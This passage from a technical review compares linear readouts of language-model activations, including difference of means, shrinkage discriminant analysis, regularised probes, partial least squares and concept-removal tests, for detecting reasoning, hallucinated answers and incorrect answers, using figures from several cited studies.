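The difference of means involves no fitting procedure, but it has a milder version of the same problem, because every training example is part of one of the two averages. With random labels and equal noise in all directions, its SNR on its own training examples is about 2√(d/p). For d = 1,024 and p = 320 that is 3.6, which gives an AUROC of 0.99 even though the labels are random. The inflation is smaller for real activations, which vary mostly along far fewer directions. It doesn't affect Nabi's scores, which are all held-out.

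### What random labels can check

Nabi's random-label probe scored 0.48 on held-out prompts, a useful check that the test labels didn't leak into training. The score doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise, because memorising one prompt's random label doesn't help it predict another's.

Nabi cites Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, as the reason for the control, but they built theirs differently. They studied probes for parts of speech, and for the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in training and test text. A probe that memorises words can therefore score well on held-out text. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity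 of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task are poor evidence about the representation.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that controls are needed but criticises this control task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the task, so the best strategy is to only memorise tags, and the task may not resemble language much.

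The idea also applies to other shortcuts, such as position in the text. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could detect an activation's position and predict the usual success rate there. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels within each position, which preserved the success rates but made individual outcomes random. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the real labels beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 AUROC.

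For Nabi's prompts, the obvious shortcut is the source dataset. Nabi did not run a control for this, but a probe could be trained to separate GSM8K and PopQA from MATH-500 and TriviaQA, so that each group contains one maths set and one factual-recall set. If that probe also scored 1.00, the original result might reflect only how easily a probe recognises where a prompt came from.

The result supports the narrower claim that averaging each class works as well as fitting a probe for telling these maths problems from these factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B. Correcting for correlated noise brings no measurable gain on a contrast this easy.

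### The direction after further training

Nabi also tested whether the direction stays the same when training changes the model. This matters for reinforcement learning methods that take a reasoning direction from the model before training and keep it fixed. The comparison used a public version of Qwen3-0.6B trained on GSM8K with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and rewards those that score above the group's average. The training raised the model's GSM8K test score modestly, from 56.3 to 60.7 per cent, according to *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger*.

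Nabi estimated new directions from the trained model's activations and compared them with the old ones. The cosine between old and new averaged 0.453 across layers for the difference of means, an angle of 63 degrees, and 0.445 for the probe. The lowest value for each was about 0.17. A probe refitted on the new activations still had an AUROC of 1.00, with two errors in 400. The distinction was still as readable as before, but its direction had changed, so a projection onto a direction fixed beforehand could lose signal that remains in the model.

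We don't know whether it did lose any, because Nabi scored each direction only on the model it came from. Tsatsos uses the cosine as a rough estimate of the share of SNR kept, assuming spherical Gaussian classes with equal variance and no change except the rotation. At the average cosine of 0.45, an original SNR of 6 would give an AUROC of 0.97, and an SNR of 12 would give 1.00. At the lowest cosine, the AUROCs would be 0.77 and 0.93. The original scores were at the ceiling, so they can't be used to determine the original SNR.

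The size of the rotation also needs confirmation. In a preliminary run with models trained only by reinforcement learning, Tsatsos found that the direction for harmful requests barely moved, with cosines of at least 0.999. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of at least 0.998 between successive post-training stages of the Olmo models, although the cosines between directions before and after post-training were only 0.72 and 0.83. Nabi's cosines come from unscaled activations, where a few very large coordinates can dominate the result. Tsatsos found that unscaled cosines for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the training fold. Nabi also ran the original model through a custom implementation, which might have contributed to the difference.

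Even a large, real rotation wouldn't determine how well the old direction works. Tsatsos applied probes from four base models to their successors, whose harmful-request directions had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The changes in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027, with no clear relation to the angle. Part of the rotation may have been perpendicular to the probe's weight vector, where it has no effect on the score. Directions built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so the movement was not specific to harmfulness. Nabi has no such comparison for reasoning.

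Other updates do damage fixed readouts. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, ran the test that Nabi left out, on a different task. Their probe identifies which of several items in the prompt belongs to a named entity. During GRPO training on code, the original probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss.

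Duan found that 43 per cent of fixed probes lost at least 0.05 in AUROC after the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to a model's weight matrices. Probes retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUROC. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. Duan ran the old and new models on the same prompts, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the original probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70.

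## Hallucinated answers: the difference of means against a trained probe

Nabi's readouts all scored at the ceiling, which hid any difference between them. Hallucinations are harder to detect, so differences between readouts can show up in the scores. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false, or that has no support in the text it should be based on. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared several linear readouts for telling hallucinated answers from factual ones. On average, the difference of means had an AUROC of 0.834, and a regularised probe had 0.952.

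The study covers three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. TruthfulQA has 4,135 answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, HaluEval-Dialogue has 20,000 conversational replies, and FaithDial has 5,848 replies that should stick to a source passage. The datasets include both the factual and the hallucinated answers, which the models process as input and don't generate. Lee and colleagues took the activation at the last token, rescaled every coordinate to zero mean and unit variance, and used five-fold cross-validation. Each cell below gives the AUROC of the difference of means, the AUROC of the L2-regularised probe, and the chance-corrected retention.

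| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.815 / 0.937 (72%) | 0.824 / 0.940 (74%) | 0.815 / 0.943 (71%) |
| HaluEval-Dialogue | 0.872 / 0.963 (80%) | 0.873 / 0.960 (81%) | 0.852 / 0.961 (76%) |
| FaithDial | 0.823 / 0.951 (72%) | 0.827 / 0.955 (72%) | 0.802 / 0.957 (66%) |

The probe outperformed the difference of means in all nine conditions, by 0.088 to 0.156. The comparison slightly favours the probe, because both readouts used the layer where the probe did best. In Nabi's study the difference of means peaked at a different layer from the probe, and it may do so here too.

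### 78 per cent or 74

Lee and colleagues write that the difference of means recovers 78 per cent of the above-chance performance (0.334/0.428). They compare it with a logistic regression without regularisation, which had an AUROC of 0.928, to keep the effects of regularisation out of their breakdown of the signal. But someone deciding whether to use the difference of means would compare it with the best probe available, and against the regularised probe the figure is 74 per cent (0.334/0.452).

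The next table compares all five readouts using the same measures. The SNR column converts the mean AUROCs with the Gaussian formula, and is approximate because Lee and colleagues' tests rejected normality in every condition.

| Readout | Mean AUROC | Chance-corrected retention | SNR | Share of the best probe's SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 | 74% | 1.37 | 58% |
| Difference of means plus four further dimensions | 0.891 | 87% | 1.74 | 74% |
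| Shrinkage discriminant analysis | 0.920 | 93% | 1.99 | 84% |
| Logistic regression, unregularised | 0.928 | 95% | 2.07 | 88% |
| Logistic regression, L2-regularised | 0.952 | 100% | 2.35 | 100% |

The paper's table comparing the difference of means with the regularised probe labels its first column "Fisher", but that column contains projections onto the raw difference of means, without the inverse covariance correction. The loss of 0.118 in AUROC therefore applies to the raw difference of means, not to the Fisher direction. Applying the Fisher correction with a usable covariance estimate recovers most of that loss.

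The paper also gives two AUROCs for the unregularised probe, 0.928 in the main text and 0.950 in an appendix on sparse probes. If 0.950 were right, regularisation would make little difference. The lower figure is more plausible, because a stronger regularisation penalty raised the probe's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 on instruction-tuned versions of the models.

### Why the covariance is hard to estimate

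The Fisher direction Σ⁻¹δ requires the within-class covariance Σ, which has about 8.4 million distinct entries in 4,096 dimensions. A training fold of FaithDial has 4,678 examples. The difficulty comes from inverting the matrix rather than from the number of entries as such, since each entry can be estimated tolerably well on its own.

Suppose the true noise has a variance of 1 in every direction. In a finite sample of n examples, some combinations of the d = 4,096 coordinates will still happen to vary very little and others a lot. The variances along the principal axes of the sample covariance S will spread from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about large random matrices. At FaithDial's size, that range is 0.004 to 3.75.

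The inverse turns 0.004 into a factor of about 240. The estimated Fisher direction therefore puts very large weight on directions that happened to have low variance in the training sample, and any error in δ along those directions grows by the same factor. For Gaussian data, S⁻¹δ keeps only about √(1 − d/n) of the attainable SNR even when δ is known exactly, whatever the true covariance is.

| Dataset | Training examples per fold | d/n for d = 4,096 | Sample variances when the true ones are all 1 | Share of attainable SNR kept |
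|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-Dialogue | 16,000 | 0.26 | 0.24 to 2.27 | 86% |
| FaithDial | 4,678 | 0.88 | 0.004 to 3.75 | 35% |
| TruthfulQA | 3,308 | 1.24 | some are exactly 0 | no inverse exists |

Errors in the class means make this worse. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) analyses the two errors separately and finds that the covariance error amplifies the bias from the means. On TruthfulQA there are fewer examples than dimensions, so S cannot be inverted. Substitutes for the inverse exist, but *Fast rate of convergence in high dimensional linear discriminant analysis* (2009) proves that the standard Fisher rule does not approach the best possible error if n/d stays below some constant less than 1.

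One option is to ignore the correlations between coordinates. The independence rule does this by dividing each coordinate of δ by its variance. *Supervised Classification Using Sparse Fisher's LDA* (2013) recounts a 2004 theorem by Peter Bickel and Elizaveta Levina: as d/n grows without limit, the error rate of the full Fisher rule tends to one half, the same as guessing, and the independence rule is preferable in that case.

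The difference of means in the hallucination study may already be an independence rule. Lee and colleagues report that all their methods use rescaled coordinates. Projecting a rescaled activation onto the rescaled difference of means gives, in the original units, the sum of δᵢxᵢ/σᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i. This is the independence rule, except that it uses each coordinate's total variance instead of its within-class variance. The two variances are close when single coordinates separate the classes weakly. If the study's difference of means is an independence rule, the method that scored 0.834 already adjusts for some coordinates being noisier than others, and the rest of the gap involves correlations between coordinates.

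### What shrinkage does

Shrinkage mixes the sample covariance with a much simpler matrix:

Σ̃ = (1 − α)S + αmI

Here I is the identity matrix, m is the average variance per direction, and α lies between 0 and 1. The mixture leaves the principal axes of S unchanged and moves the variances along them towards the average. With α = 0.2, the FaithDial range of 0.004 to 3.75 becomes 0.20 to 3.20. The largest variance is now 16 times the smallest, down from about 900, and the inverse no longer has extremely large values.

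Shrinkage discriminant analysis scores an activation by projecting it onto Σ̃⁻¹δ. With α = 0 this direction is the raw sample estimate of the Fisher direction, and with α = 1 it is the difference of means. Values in between correct for the strong, well-measured correlations and make little correction for the doubtful ones. Lee and colleagues used the method of Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, which computes α from the data to minimise the expected squared error in the estimated covariance matrix.

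The mean AUROC was 0.920. Shrinkage recovered 0.086 of the 0.118 gap between the difference of means and the regularised probe, or 73 per cent (63 per cent on the SNR scale). All three readouts are single directions, so the loss came from the choice of direction, not from the reduction to one number.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the remaining 0.032 reflects non-Gaussian structure or an implicit selection of features by the L2 penalty. There is a duller possibility, which is that the amount of shrinkage was wrong for the purpose. If the probe used squared error instead of the logistic loss, its penalised weights would be proportional to

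(S + κI)⁻¹δ

where κ grows with the penalty. The shrinkage direction has the same form, with κ = αm/(1 − α). The two methods therefore search the same family of directions and differ mainly in how they set κ. Lee and colleagues chose the probe's penalty after a sweep that measured detection performance, but the Ledoit–Wolf formula aims at an accurate covariance matrix. *Regularization in High-Dimensional Regression and Classification via Random Matrix Theory* (2020) points out that shrinkage which is optimal for estimating the matrix need not be optimal for classification. A sweep over α would show how much of the 0.032 this explains.

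Nonlinear structure is an unlikely explanation. A small neural network with 256 hidden units, trained at the same layers, came within 0.002 of the regularised probe in all nine conditions. The paper's title is right in the sense that the classes differ by a shift in their means, and a linear boundary captures the difference. But projecting onto the shift is not the best way to detect it.

### Why whitening hurt

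Whitening multiplies the activations by S^−½, so that every direction has a variance of 1 in the training data. Equal noise in all directions makes the Fisher direction easy to find. But when Lee and colleagues whitened the activations before fitting the regularised probe, its AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790, below that of the plain difference of means.

A probe with no penalty could undo the whitening by adjusting its weights, but a penalty limits this. Before whitening, a direction with little variance needs a large weight to affect the score, and the penalty discourages large weights. After whitening, the penalty applies equally to all directions, including those whose variance looked low only by chance. A heavily penalised probe points along the difference of the class means, which is S^−½δ in whitened space. In the original activation space, this direction is S⁻¹δ, the Fisher estimate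 with no shrinkage.

The damage appears on new examples. For example, a FaithDial direction with a true variance of 1 and a sample variance of 0.004 has, after whitening, a variance of 1 in the training data and about 240 in the test data, so its noise can dominate the score. Whitening with the true covariance would avoid this problem.

### The removal test

Lee and colleagues also deleted the difference of means from every activation and tried to detect hallucinations from what was left. If u is the unit vector along δ, the deletion replaces x with

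x′ = x − (x·u)u

The mean AUROC fell to 0.499, with a range of 0.490 to 0.506 across the nine conditions. Lee and colleagues take this as confirmation that the direction is necessary and list it among their reasons for thinking the signal is genuine.

The test would have given the same answer on almost any data. Deleting u reduces the gap between the class means to δ − (δ·u)u, which is zero. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE*, a paper on erasing concepts from activations, that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the class means are equal. This holds for any convex loss, including the cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises.

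If the classes share a mean μ, no linear score w·x + b can have a lower loss than the best constant guess. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score, which is c = w·μ + b for both classes. The classifier's loss is therefore at least the loss from giving every example the score c. If the means differ, a linear score can improve on the best constant guess. At that guess, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w is −π(1 − π)δ, where π is the share of positives and δ is the difference of means. This gradient isn't zero, so adding a small weight along δ lowers the loss.

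Lee and colleagues estimated δ inside each training fold to avoid artefacts. This is good practice for the score of 0.834, but it determines the result of the removal test. Removing δ makes the class means of the training examples exactly equal, which leaves the probe nothing to fit. This holds even on TruthfulQA, where a probe with more weights than examples could otherwise fit any labels, because a boundary that separated the two classes would also have to separate their means. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a probe fitted after this kind of erasure has an AUROC of 0.5 on the fitting data by construction, so the score is no evidence about new data.

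The outcome also doesn't measure how much signal the deleted direction held. If the correlation between x₁ and x₂ in the first section's two-coordinate example rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the difference of means still has an SNR of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76, but the Fisher direction now has an SNR of 7.1 and an AUROC of almost exactly 1. Deleting the difference of means leaves only x₂, so detection falls to chance (an AUROC of 0.5), even though the deleted direction had only 14 per cent of the attainable SNR.

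The hallucination data show the same pattern. By the theorem, no probe can use the remainder on its own, but adding four dimensions to the difference of means raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.891. The added dimensions help by cancelling noise, as x₂ does, so testing the remainder alone will not detect their contribution.

Deleting the direction of the better classifier can leave more of the label readable than deleting the difference of means. With the original correlation of 0.8, the Fisher direction has an AUROC of 0.88. After it is deleted, a new probe on the remaining dimension still reaches 0.63, because part of the difference between the means survives. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, describe the same effect with trained classifiers, where a new classifier can often still recover the label after the first one's direction is deleted. Their method, iterative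 nullspace projection, therefore repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes its direction. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, compared the two approaches on gender in word embeddings. One deletion along the difference of means was enough to stop linear classifiers from recovering gender, while the iterative method needed 10 to 15. A nonlinear classifier was still 81.6 per cent accurate after the single deletion.

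The theorem covers only convex losses, so it doesn't apply to AUROC. Suppose all negatives score 0, 90 per cent of positives score 1, and the rest score −9. Both class means are 0, yet the score ranks 90 per cent of pairs correctly. Logistic regression would not learn this score, because it penalizes the outliers too heavily. Haghighatkhah and colleagues give similar counterexamples, in which a few outliers pull a class's mean away from most of its members, and a good linear classifier remains after the deletion.

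### An early objection

A 2023 LessWrong forum post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, ran the same test while studying contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that looks for a truth direction in unlabelled activations. On the model UnifiedQA, deleting the direction CCS found lowered a new CCS probe's accuracy only from 92 to 91 per cent. Deleting the difference of means lowered the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50 per cent. The post concluded that a single direction contained all the linearly available information and that CCS had failed to find it.

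A commenter replied that the result "may be more a fact about linear algebra" than about language models. The commenter had made artificial data in which two separate coordinates each predicted the label, and found that deleting the difference of means also left nothing a linear classifier could use. The post's author agreed that the effect wasn't specific to neural networks, but pointed out that outliers can break it.

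Another commenter showed algebraically that if a score v·x captures the label, deleting the direction Σv leaves only directions uncorrelated with that score. When v is the Fisher direction, Σv is the difference of means, so the direction to delete is usually not the best one for reading the label.

A later reader asked why logistic regression doesn't find the difference of means if that direction contains everything. The answer was that a classifier only needs a direction that classifies well, and a direction that makes other classifiers fail may be worse at classifying. The figures of 0.834 and 0.952 support this.

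A small steering experiment by Lee and colleagues, whose outcome was not fixed in advance, gives better evidence that the difference of means matters. They added multiples of this direction to Qwen2.5-7B's activations at layer 18 while the model answered TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. The score differed by 0.058 between the two ends of the range of multiples, and at both ends it lay outside the scores for all ten random directions. The regularised probe's direction had a weaker and less regular effect. The difference of means may therefore be better for steering the model but worse for detecting hallucinated answers, although the experiment covered only one model and one dataset.

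### Frozen and retrained probes

Whether a removal test is informative depends on where the deleted directions come from and which probe is used afterwards. A frozen probe is trained before the deletion and applied after it. If it fails, it relied on something in the deleted directions. A retrained probe is fitted after the deletion, and if it succeeds, the information is still there in linear form.

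In *Beyond Accuracy: What Language-Subspace Interventions Capture, Remove, and Improve*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) used both differences of means and trained probes to test whether a ten-dimensional subspace contained all the information about which of eleven languages a maths problem was written in. They computed the mean activation for each language on 7,500 translated problems and took the ten dimensions along which those means differ. They then removed these dimensions from the activations for 250 problems from another dataset and tested the probes on what remained.

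The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 100 per cent to between 24 and 36 per cent in three of the four models. In the fourth, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, it fell only to 95 per cent. The retrained probe stayed above 99.7 per cent in every setting. Chance is about 9 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the frozen probe would have concluded that the deletion removed most of the language information from three models.

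The frozen probe's failure doesn't show that the deleted dimensions were specific to language. Deleting the ten dimensions with the most variance, which Punglia and colleagues found without using language labels, did about as much harm in the same three models. Deleting ten random dimensions did no harm.

The retrained probe's success is informative here because the probe could have failed. The deletion equalises the language means on the problems that supplied the subspace. On the second dataset the means differ in slightly different directions, and the remaining difference was enough to train a new probe. Lee and colleagues could run a similar test by deleting one dataset's difference of means and retraining on another dataset. The new probe would very probably still work. The directions for different hallucination datasets have an average cosine of only about 0.12, so deleting one would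 leave 99 per cent of the length of another.

### The direction on other text

The low cosine also limits what the 74 per cent retention means in practice, because that figure is for a direction estimated from the same dataset as the test. Lee and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to different types of hallucination. To support this, they split TruthfulQA by question category and found a cosine of 0.85 between the directions from the two halves. But the halves also share a format, which could equally explain the high cosine. Answer length alone gives AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61, which rules it out as a simple shortcut. However, the study has no word-count baseline like Nabi's, so we don't know how much wording contributes.

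In a pilot, Lee and colleagues collected 817 TruthfulQA answers written by the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, of which 447 were factual and 370 hallucinated. The difference of means from the ready-made answers did no better than chance on them, with an AUROC of 0.477, and its cosine with the difference of means for the model's own answers was −0.095. They give no matching score for the trained probe, so we can't tell from the pilot whether the probe would have transferred any better.

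## Correct and incorrect answers: a subspace of two to eight dimensions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how many dimensions a readout needs to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. In 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, performance peaked at two to eight dimensions and then fell. They concluded that the signal occupies a subspace of about that size, but the peak depends on the fitting method and the number of labels as well as on the signal.

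The main dataset was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, each with correct and incorrect answers. Cho and colleagues ran the models on these ready-made answers and recorded the activation at the last token. They kept all answers to a question in the same cross-validation fold, so no test question appeared in training.

### How partial least squares picks directions

Cho and colleagues chose the dimensions by partial least squares (PLS). PLS finds directions along which the activations vary with the label, whereas principal component analysis ignores the labels and keeps the directions with the most variance.

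Krämer and Sugiyama (2010), in *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression*, set out the steps. The first direction is the unit vector w that maximises the squared covariance between the score w·x and the label. This covariance equals w·c, where c lists the covariance of each coordinate with the label, so the best w points along c. For labels of 0 and 1,

c = π(1 − π)δ

where π is the share of positives and δ is the difference of means. The first PLS direction is therefore the difference of means. To find the second, one subtracts from each coordinate the part that the first score predicts, and then looks for the direction with the greatest covariance in what remains. Each further component repeats this step, so the components are uncorrelated in the training data. After k steps, the chosen directions span the same space as

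δ, Sδ, S²δ, …, Sᵏ⁻¹δ

where S is the sample covariance matrix. A classifier then works with the k component scores alone.

The table gives AUROCs for six of the models. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses the Fisher direction computed from the sample covariance, and the last column is for an L2-regularised probe on the full activation.

| Model | 1 component | 3 | 8 | 32 | LDA | Full probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
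| GPT-2 | 0.718 | 0.758 | 0.720 | 0.621 | 0.549 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.750 | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.673 | 0.613 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.817 | 0.861 | 0.830 | 0.751 | 0.734 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.887 | 0.917 | 0.910 | 0.881 | 0.842 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.890 | 0.843 | 0.840 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.849 | 0.805 | 0.92 |

The fall is steepest in GPT-2, the smallest model, from 0.76 at three components to 0.62 at 32. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest, the fall is only from 0.951 to 0.939.

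### Why the scores fall

The harm comes from how PLS uses the extra dimensions, not from the dimensions themselves, because the full probe has access to all of them and does better than the 32-component readout in every row.

*Partial least squares discriminant analysis* (Brereton and Lloyd, 2014) shows that, for two classes of equal size, PLS with one component gives the same classifications as assigning each example to the nearer class mean. With all the non-zero components, it gives the same classifications as LDA. The sweep therefore starts at the difference of means and moves towards the Fisher estimate without shrinkage, S⁻¹δ. As the hallucination data showed, this estimate is poor when there are few examples per dimension. Here each training fold had at most about 1,300 answers, and the activations have 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and 3,584 in Qwen2-7B. In all nine models with an LDA score,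 the 32-component AUROC lies between the peak AUROC and the LDA AUROC.

A noisy covariance estimate explains LDA's disadvantage better than the reason Cho and colleagues give, which is that LDA produces a single direction and "cannot express multi-dimensional structure". The full probe also has a single direction, yet it scores 0.80 on GPT-2, where LDA scores 0.549.

The same rise and fall occurs in ordinary regression. In *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation*, Lu, Goodhill and Hu (2026) study data with about as many features as examples. The prediction error of PLS falls as components are added, then rises towards that of unregularised least squares. They also tested a method that searches the same k-dimensional space but chooses its weights to minimise leave-one-out error instead of training error. In their simulations, this method's error rose only mildly with k, so most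 of the rise in PLS's error came from fitting the weights to minimise training error.

The number of components also understates how flexible PLS is, because the labels determine the directions as well as the weights on them. Krämer and Sugiyama measure this flexibility in degrees of freedom, or how strongly the fitted values respond to changes in the labels. On an ozone dataset with 12 variables and 50 training examples, PLS with three components already used more than 10 degrees of freedom. *So you think you can PLS-DA?* warns that the method overfits easily and needs cross-validation. Cho and colleagues cross-validated properly, fitting PLS on the training folds only. They also checked that choosing k by its test score didn't inflate the results. For Qwen2-7B, a nested procedure that chose k within the training data scored 0.905, against 0.910 for a fixed k of 8.

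The scores are therefore fair estimates of how well each readout performs with this many labels. Cho and colleagues attribute the decline above 16 dimensions to "overfitting to training noise". If so, the peak is where the benefit of a better direction stops making up for the extra estimation error, and it should move with the number of labels and the penalty. They did not repeat the sweep with different training set sizes and penalties, which would test this directly.

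The best number of components varies between the paper's experiments. In the main sweep, Qwen2-7B peaks on TruthfulQA at five components with an AUROC of 0.896. In a second sweep, it peaks at 12 components with 0.929, although eight score almost the same. The same model peaks at three components on science questions (SciQ), five on fact-checking (FEVER) and two on commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA).

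### From the peak to the dimension of the signal

Even with unlimited data, the best number of PLS components could exceed the number of dimensions in the signal. In the first section's two-coordinate example, the class means differ only in x₁, and x₁ and x₂ have a within-class correlation of 0.8. The first PLS component is x₁, which has an AUROC of 0.76. With two components, a trained classifier can find the Fisher direction, which has an AUROC of 0.88. The sweep would peak at two components, although the Fisher direction is a single dimension.

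In general, PLS with the true covariance Σ reaches the Fisher direction after r components, where r is the number of different noise variances among the principal axes on which δ has a nonzero projection. A polynomial of degree r − 1 can take any chosen values at r points, so one such polynomial equals 1/λ at each of these variances λ. Applying it to Σ and multiplying by δ gives Σ⁻¹δ as a combination of δ, Σδ, …, Σʳ⁻¹δ, the vectors available to PLS with r components. In the example, the variances are 1.8 and 0.2, so r is 2. If the noise were equal in all directions, r would be 1, however many features separated the classes.

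Other results in the study point to a single dimension. Cho and colleagues describe the two classes as roughly Gaussian clusters with similar covariance, and for such classes the log-odds depend on one direction. They also tried several nonlinear classifiers, including nearest neighbours and a kernel support vector machine, on eight PLS components, and none consistently beat the linear one. A classifier with a separate covariance for each class scored slightly higher than the linear one on Qwen2-7B (0.921 against 0.910), but the scores varied between folds by about 0.04.

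Their removal tests do not settle the number of dimensions. Deleting one direction with RLACE reduced the AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51 in five models. But after iterative nullspace projection deleted 32 directions, Qwen2-7B still had an AUROC of 0.75, which is hard to reconcile with a signal confined to eight dimensions. As with the hallucination data, the two methods differ in how much of the gap between the class means they remove, so each count depends on the method as well as the signal.

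### The nearer class mean

Cho and colleagues also tested a simpler classifier, which assigns an activation to the class with the nearer mean. To rank examples, one can compare the squared distances to the two means:

‖x − μ₀‖² − ‖x − μ₁‖² = 2δ·x + constant

The terms in ‖x‖² cancel, so in the full activation space this rule is a projection onto the difference of means. Its AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.91 across nine models and matched that of one-component PLS to three decimal places in every one. These scores come from coordinates rescaled to unit variance, although Cho and colleagues call the activations raw. Without rescaling, the AUROC was 0.469 on GPT-2, slightly worse than chance, but barely changed on Llama-3.2-3B (0.904 against 0.910).

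With eight PLS components, the same rule gained between 0.034 and 0.081, averaging 0.057. The gain comes from the PLS coordinates, which are uncorrelated in the training data and so correct for part of the shared noise. Because δ already lies in the PLS subspace, the nearest-mean rule would give exactly the same scores there as in the full space if the axes were perpendicular and equally scaled.

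The two-coordinate example shows the effect. With equal class sizes, x₁ has a variance of 1.25 over the two classes together and a covariance of 0.8 with x₂. The second component is therefore x₂ − 0.64x₁, up to sign. The class means differ by 1 on the first component and by −0.64 on the second, so the nearest-mean score is

x₁ − 0.64(x₂ − 0.64x₁) = 1.41x₁ − 0.64x₂

Its AUROC is 0.85, most of the way from the difference of means (0.76) to the Fisher direction (0.88).

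In all nine models, the nearest-mean rule scored within 0.02 of a linear probe trained on the same eight PLS components. A trained classifier therefore adds little once PLS has found those components. But PLS uses the labels to choose them, so the result doesn't show that two class means can replace training.

The probe on the full activation is the more useful comparison. Averaged over the nine models, the AUROC is 0.814 for the difference of means, 0.871 for the nearest-mean rule in eight PLS dimensions, and 0.898 for the full probe. Measured above the chance level of 0.5, the difference of means retains 79 per cent of the full probe's AUROC and the nearest-mean rule retains 93 per cent. For hallucinated answers, the difference of means retains 74 per cent.

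These percentages are approximate, because results for the same set-up differ between the study's experiments. The reported folds, token position and penalty are the same, but the AUROC of an eight-component readout on Qwen2-7B ranges from 0.885 to 0.924, a spread almost as large as the gaps in question. For eight of the nine models, all but Mistral-7B, the full probe still beats the highest subspace score in any of the experiments. However, in the transfer experiment the full probe's own-dataset score on GPT-2 is 0.73 instead of 0.80, which would place it below the three-component readout. The safest conclusion is that eight well-chosen dimensions come close to the full probe on this dataset and may equal it.

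### How many labels it takes

Cho and colleagues report that 25 labelled examples (or 25 per class, as another passage suggests) achieve 89 per cent of full-data performance on GPT-2. They fitted both PLS and the class means on these examples alone, and the AUROC was 0.69. The full-data AUROC was 0.76, and the full probe's was 0.80. After subtracting the chance level of 0.5 from each score, the small sample retains 73 per cent of the full-data performance and 63 per cent of the full probe's.

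| Labels | GPT-2, nearest mean | Qwen2-7B, nearest mean |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.780 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.869 |
| 200 | 0.78 | 0.893 |
| 400 | not tested | 0.907 |

About 100 labels are enough to reach 90 per cent after correcting for chance. Relative to the largest number of labels tested, 100 labels retain 93 per cent on GPT-2 and 91 per cent on Qwen2-7B. A logistic regression on the same PLS components needed about as many labels, so the nearest-mean rule doesn't explain why so few are needed.

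PLS itself may help when labels are scarce. In *P2LD*, Inoue extracted one PLS component from each layer of two mixture-of-experts models and combined them in a logistic regression to detect hallucinations. With all the training data, this did about as well as an earlier probe called SAPLMA, and with few labels it did better and varied less. The detector uses one number from each layer, so it isn't a one-dimensional readout of a single activation.

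### Other datasets and the model's own answers

Fewer dimensions also helped when Cho and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA and tested on other datasets. On Qwen2-7B, five PLS components raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.64 on SciQ, from 0.47 to 0.61 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.69 to 0.79 on FEVER. In a separate experiment, transfer between the same datasets in the same model gave AUROCs of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.72, so the size of the benefit depends on the set-up.

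The value of building an activation readout also depends on how well the model can answer directly. Cho and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B whether each answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to produce confident mistakes, this method scored 0.477, while the nearest-mean rule scored 0.929. Asking the model scored slightly higher than the rule on CommonsenseQA, 0.925 against 0.914, but 0.015 lower on SciQ and 0.032 lower on FEVER.

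Performance also fell sharply on answers the model chose itself. On CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice questions, the readout had an AUROC of 0.957 for supplied answers and 0.688 for Qwen2-7B's own. Most of the study's scores therefore describe how well one can classify answers someone else wrote.

### Dimensions the model uses

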